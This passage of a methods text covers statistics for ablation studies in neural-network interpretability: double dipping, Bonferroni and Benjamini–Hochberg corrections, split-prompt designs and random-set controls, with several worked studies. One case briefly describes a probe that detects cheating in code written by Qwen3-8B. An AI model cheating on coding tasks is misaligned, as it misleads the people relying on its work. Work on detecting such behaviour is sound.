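The problem grows with the number of candidates. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers* simulated 160 samples with 20,000 features of pure noise and trained a classifier to separate two arbitrary groups. Test accuracy was 91 per cent when features were selected on all the data, but only 45 to 56 per cent, about the same as guessing, when they were selected on the training samples alone.

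Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, call this mistake "double dipping". They add that reusing data distorts the results only if the selection and the result are not independent. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* likewise objects to the claim that using data twice always invalidates a test. The selection and the result are clearly dependent when a mask is trained to preserve the right answer and then scored on how well it does so. Choosing heads by their attention patterns and then ablating them on the same prompts is less circular, though new prompts are still safer.

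Testing a mask on new prompts rules out a chance fit to the original ones, but the mask may still create a solution that the full model does not use. The earlier mask that produced "is" after men's names and "when" after women's would probably work on new sentences too, because they follow the same pattern. A test should therefore also ablate the chosen components in the full model and compare the damage with a control.

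### How many false positives to expect from 144 heads

Suppose a researcher ablates each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small and tests at the 5 per cent level whether its effect differs from zero. If no head matters, the researcher should expect 144 × 0.05, or about 7, false positives. If the tests are also independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁴⁴, or 99.9 per cent.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests:

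**0.05 / 144 ≈ 0.00035**

Testing 144 heads at the Bonferroni threshold of 0.05 / 144 keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5 per cent, even if the tests are not independent, but it misses many small real effects. A search can use the looser *Benjamini–Hochberg* procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the accepted heads. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most k × 0.05 / 144, and accepts the first k heads. If it accepts 20 heads, the threshold is about 0.007, 20 times the Bonferroni threshold.

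*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows how running many tests without a correction can produce false positives. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent responses to the people's emotions. The paper repeats the mistake with a copy of BERT whose weights are random. It tests many directions in the network's activations for a correlation with whether a film review is positive, and several pass at the 5 per cent level. According to the paper, a correction should remove them. The paper argues for stricter statistics throughout interpretability, except in exploratory work.

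A head can pass a corrected significance threshold even if its effect is too small to matter. Few heads have an effect of exactly zero, so with enough prompts nearly all 144 would pass even the Bonferroni threshold. Comparing the chosen heads' effects with those of other heads is more informative than comparing them with zero.

### A worked study

Splitting the prompts avoids most of the multiple-comparison problem, because the researcher can search through every head but test only one list:

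1. Divide the prompts at random into a search half and a test half.
2. On the search half, rank the heads by slopes, fitted gates, a trained mask or single ablations.
3. Freeze the list and write down the predicted effect, the measure and the control.
4. Ablate the listed heads on the test half.
5. Repeat step 4 with random sets of the same size, taking the same number of heads from each layer.

Matching the layers matters because changes in early layers can affect everything after them, so a list of early heads could have a larger effect than a random set only because of its position. Comparison with random sets can also reverse a conclusion. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) examined a model of gene activity and ranked its heads by how well their attention matched known gene regulation. Ablating the top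 50 did no significant harm, but ablating random heads did. Without the random comparison, the first result might have suggested that almost any 50 heads could be removed without significant harm.

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, followed most of this procedure on GPT-2 small. Each of 200 prompts listed four random words and then repeated the first three, so the correct next word was the fourth. Huang zeroed each head on 100 prompts, selected the five with the largest effects, and then measured those same five on the other 100. On average, ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412, which reduces its probability by about a third. The average drop was 0.029 for random sets of five heads and 0.051 for sets matched by layer.

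To get a p-value, Huang drew B = 1,000 random sets and counted the number k that did at least as much damage as the chosen heads:

**p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)**

None of the 1,000 random sets had an effect as large as the tested set's, so p = 1/1,001, or about 0.001. Reaching 0.05 takes only 19 random sets. Testing all 144 heads separately at the Bonferroni threshold would take at least 2,879 draws per head.

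This result shows that the effects hold on new prompts of the same kind, but it doesn't show that these heads do the copying. The top five heads were very likely to beat random heads on the second half, because the ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same on both halves, with a rank correlation of 0.974. The usual explanation of this kind of copying also requires one head to build on another, but three of the five are in the first layer, where no earlier head can supply them with information.

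Huang also averaged the effects of single ablations and did not remove the five heads together. If their effects add up, removing all five should lower the log-probability by about 5 × 0.412 = 2.1, making the right word about eight times less probable. A smaller drop would suggest that the heads' contributions overlap, and a larger one that the heads compensate for each other. The drop of 2.1 would be a good prediction to state before a further experiment.

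A riskier prediction was that the heads matter more for copying than for other tasks. Ablating them also lowered the log-probability of correct answers to addition problems, by about two thirds as much as for copying. The difference was 0.139 (p = 0.078). Huang then ran a single larger study, planned in advance, with 500 prompts per task, and the difference shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274). The evidence does not support the claim that these heads are specific to copying. Addition is also a poor comparison task because the model got every answer wrong, so there was no working ability to damage.

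Replication on new prompts can't reveal a mistake in the ablation itself. An attention block joins the outputs of its heads into one long vector, then multiplies it by a matrix that mixes them. Huang found existing code that zeroed part of the resulting vector, which removed a mixture of all the heads' contributions instead of a single head's. The measured effects had a correlation of only 0.057 with those of correct ablations, and the two methods' top five heads did not overlap. Researchers can avoid this mistake by checking, before the search begins, that the code changes only the intended head.

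### When single ablations are a good search

Huang used hard ablation for both the search and the test. This is sensible with 144 heads, since the whole study took 199 seconds on a laptop. The sweep measures effects directly, so there are no estimates to verify, but it still misses redundant components.

When there are more components, a method that takes less compute can screen them first. *ObserverBench* (2026) ranked 784 heads by their attention, ablated only the top 32 on a separate set of prompts, and selected eight. It then tested these on 256 further prompts against control heads from the same layers with similar attention and output size. Ablating the selected heads did much more damage than ablating the controls. The study matched the controls without looking at their ablation effects, so it could not have picked controls with unusually small effects to make the selected heads look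 important.

### When a trained mask can test a hypothesis

A mask can serve as a test if the hypothesis specifies what the model should output after each intervention. Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, studied prompts that give values to x and y and then ask LLaMA-13B for their sum or difference. They hypothesised that some components copy the value of x to the end of the prompt, whatever the operation. This makes two predictions:

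- If these components take their outputs from a prompt with a different x, the model should give that prompt's answer.
- If they take their outputs from a prompt with a different operation, the answer should not change.

Davies and colleagues trained a mask over 1,640 heads and MLP blocks to satisfy both predictions on 90 examples, and tested it on 90 others. They also tested it on multiplication, which they had left out of the training. The table gives the percentage of answers whose first digit matched the prediction:

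| Components replaced | Different x | Different operation | Different x, multiplication | Different operation, with multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 91 | 11 | 93 |
| Ten, trained on the first prediction only | 93 | 11 | 82 | 13 |
| Ten, trained on both predictions | 84 | 82 | 84 | 91 |

The mask trained on only the first prediction selected ten late MLP blocks. These probably write the finished answer, so replacing them changes the answer both when x differs and when the operation differs. The second prediction ruled them out, and the new mask selected nine heads, mostly in the middle layers, and one MLP block.

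The multiplication result is the strongest evidence, because the components behaved as predicted on an operation the mask was never trained on. The scores for addition and subtraction may be slightly too high, since Davies and colleagues chose the strength of the sparsity penalty partly based on accuracy on the held-out examples. Another useful control would be to train the same kind of mask to produce an effect that the hypothesis rules out. If that also worked with ten components, the original success would be much weaker evidence for the hypothesis.

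*Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) tests whether a model computes a particular intermediate value. It trains a mask to find neurons within one block whose outputs cluster by that value, then removes those neurons from the full model to check whether the behaviour depends on them.

### Two cases from September 2026

Tiwari and colleagues, who compared what a truth probe detects with what Gemma's answers depend on, also searched with a mask. They gave each of 16,384 autoencoder features a weight between 0 and 1 and trained the weights to reproduce the probe's output with as little total weight as possible. They then removed the 16 features with the highest weights from the model and compared the effect with that of other sets of 16:

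| How the features were chosen | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| Trained mask | 17.6% |
| High in both the probe and gradient rankings | 12.1% |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| Highest gradients | 5.4% |
| Random | 0.8% |

The search and the test used overlapping data, because the researchers fitted the mask to their full set of activations. They ran a held-out check on other feature sets but not on this one. The circularity is mild, though, because they trained the mask to match the probe, not to flip answers.

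Removing 16 random features is a weak control because most autoencoder features are inactive on any given prompt, so removing them changes almost nothing. The features most aligned with the probe are a better comparison. Removing them eliminated more than twice as much of the activation as removing the features high in both rankings, but flipped half as many answers, so the size of the change does not explain the difference in flipped answers.

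A second probe shows why the ablation step matters. Tiwari and colleagues trained a mask for a probe that detects cheating in code written by Qwen3-8B. Removing the mask's top 50 features changed 32.7 per cent of the probe's predictions on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, but only 2.1 per cent on the model's real activations. The mask had explained the reconstruction rather than the model, because the reconstruction had preserved only 26 per cent of the probe's signal.

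Keng and Sun tested two versions of Llama 3.1 8B on specialist vocabulary, one of which had been trained further on medical text. They ranked heads and MLP blocks by how accurately each one's direct contribution picked the right answer, then zeroed the highest-ranked ones together. When the models had to choose a medical term's definition from five options, zeroing the top 20 components reduced both models to chance, while zeroing random components lowered accuracy more gradually. Zeroing one model's top-ranked components in the other model did about as much damage.

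Removing components together was essential. Removing one head by itself lowered the models' scores by 6.5 and 7.3 percentage points, but removing any other head in the top five by itself lowered them by no more than 0.7. The random comparison could be stronger, since it seems to use only one random ordering and does not match components by layer. With a single random set, the formula above cannot give a p-value below 0.5.

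On a second task, the models had to decide whether a word was jargon. Removing the top components lowered accuracy little more than removing random ones, and Keng and Sun conclude that the task relies on many components. But the intact models scored only 58.8 and 53.1 per cent on this two-option task, so accuracy had little room to fall before reaching chance. Huang's study measured log-probability to avoid the same problem with addition, where accuracy was already zero. That measure could also show whether the top components affect the jargon decision more than random ones do.

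### When the hypothesis concerns degree

A response curve is the right test for a hypothesis about how strongly a behaviour depends on a component. In the toy model, for instance, if a and b together send more signal than the model needs, L should not drop when both are turned down slightly. Removing them completely could not test this prediction.

The researcher should choose the gate values beforehand and report them all, because picking the most striking value afterwards is another search. The same applies to the number of components removed. When Tiwari and colleagues removed increasing numbers of the features that ranked high for both the probe and the gradients, the share of flipped answers rose to 31 per cent at 96 features, then fell to 10 per cent at 126 because the last features pushed the answer the other way. Testing only the removal of all 126 would have made the group look much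 less important than most of it was.

### Choosing a method

| Research question | Method | Required control | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of a few hundred components might matter? | Ablate each one alone | A correction for multiple tests, or new prompts | These are candidates, but the others may be redundant |
| Which of many thousands might matter? | Rank by slopes, then ablate the highest | Real ablation on separate prompts | The confirmed components have an effect, but the ranking may have missed others |
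| Which groups can do the task? | Fitted gates or a trained mask, with several seeds | New prompts, and the same training on a random model or a nonsense task | The group can do the task, though the model may not use it that way |
| Does the behaviour depend on this list? | Ablate the whole list on new prompts | Random sets with the same size and layers | The model depends on the list more than on similar sets, for this replacement value |
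| Is the list specific to this task? | Ablate it on another task too | A second task that the model does well, and random sets | The list matters more for this task than for the one compared |
| Do some components carry out a particular step? | Train a mask on the outputs the hypothesis predicts | New prompts, an untrained variant of the task and a false hypothesis | Some set of components behaves as predicted |
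| How does the behaviour change as a component weakens? | Response curve at gate values chosen beforehand | The same curve for similar components | The shape of the response over the range tested |
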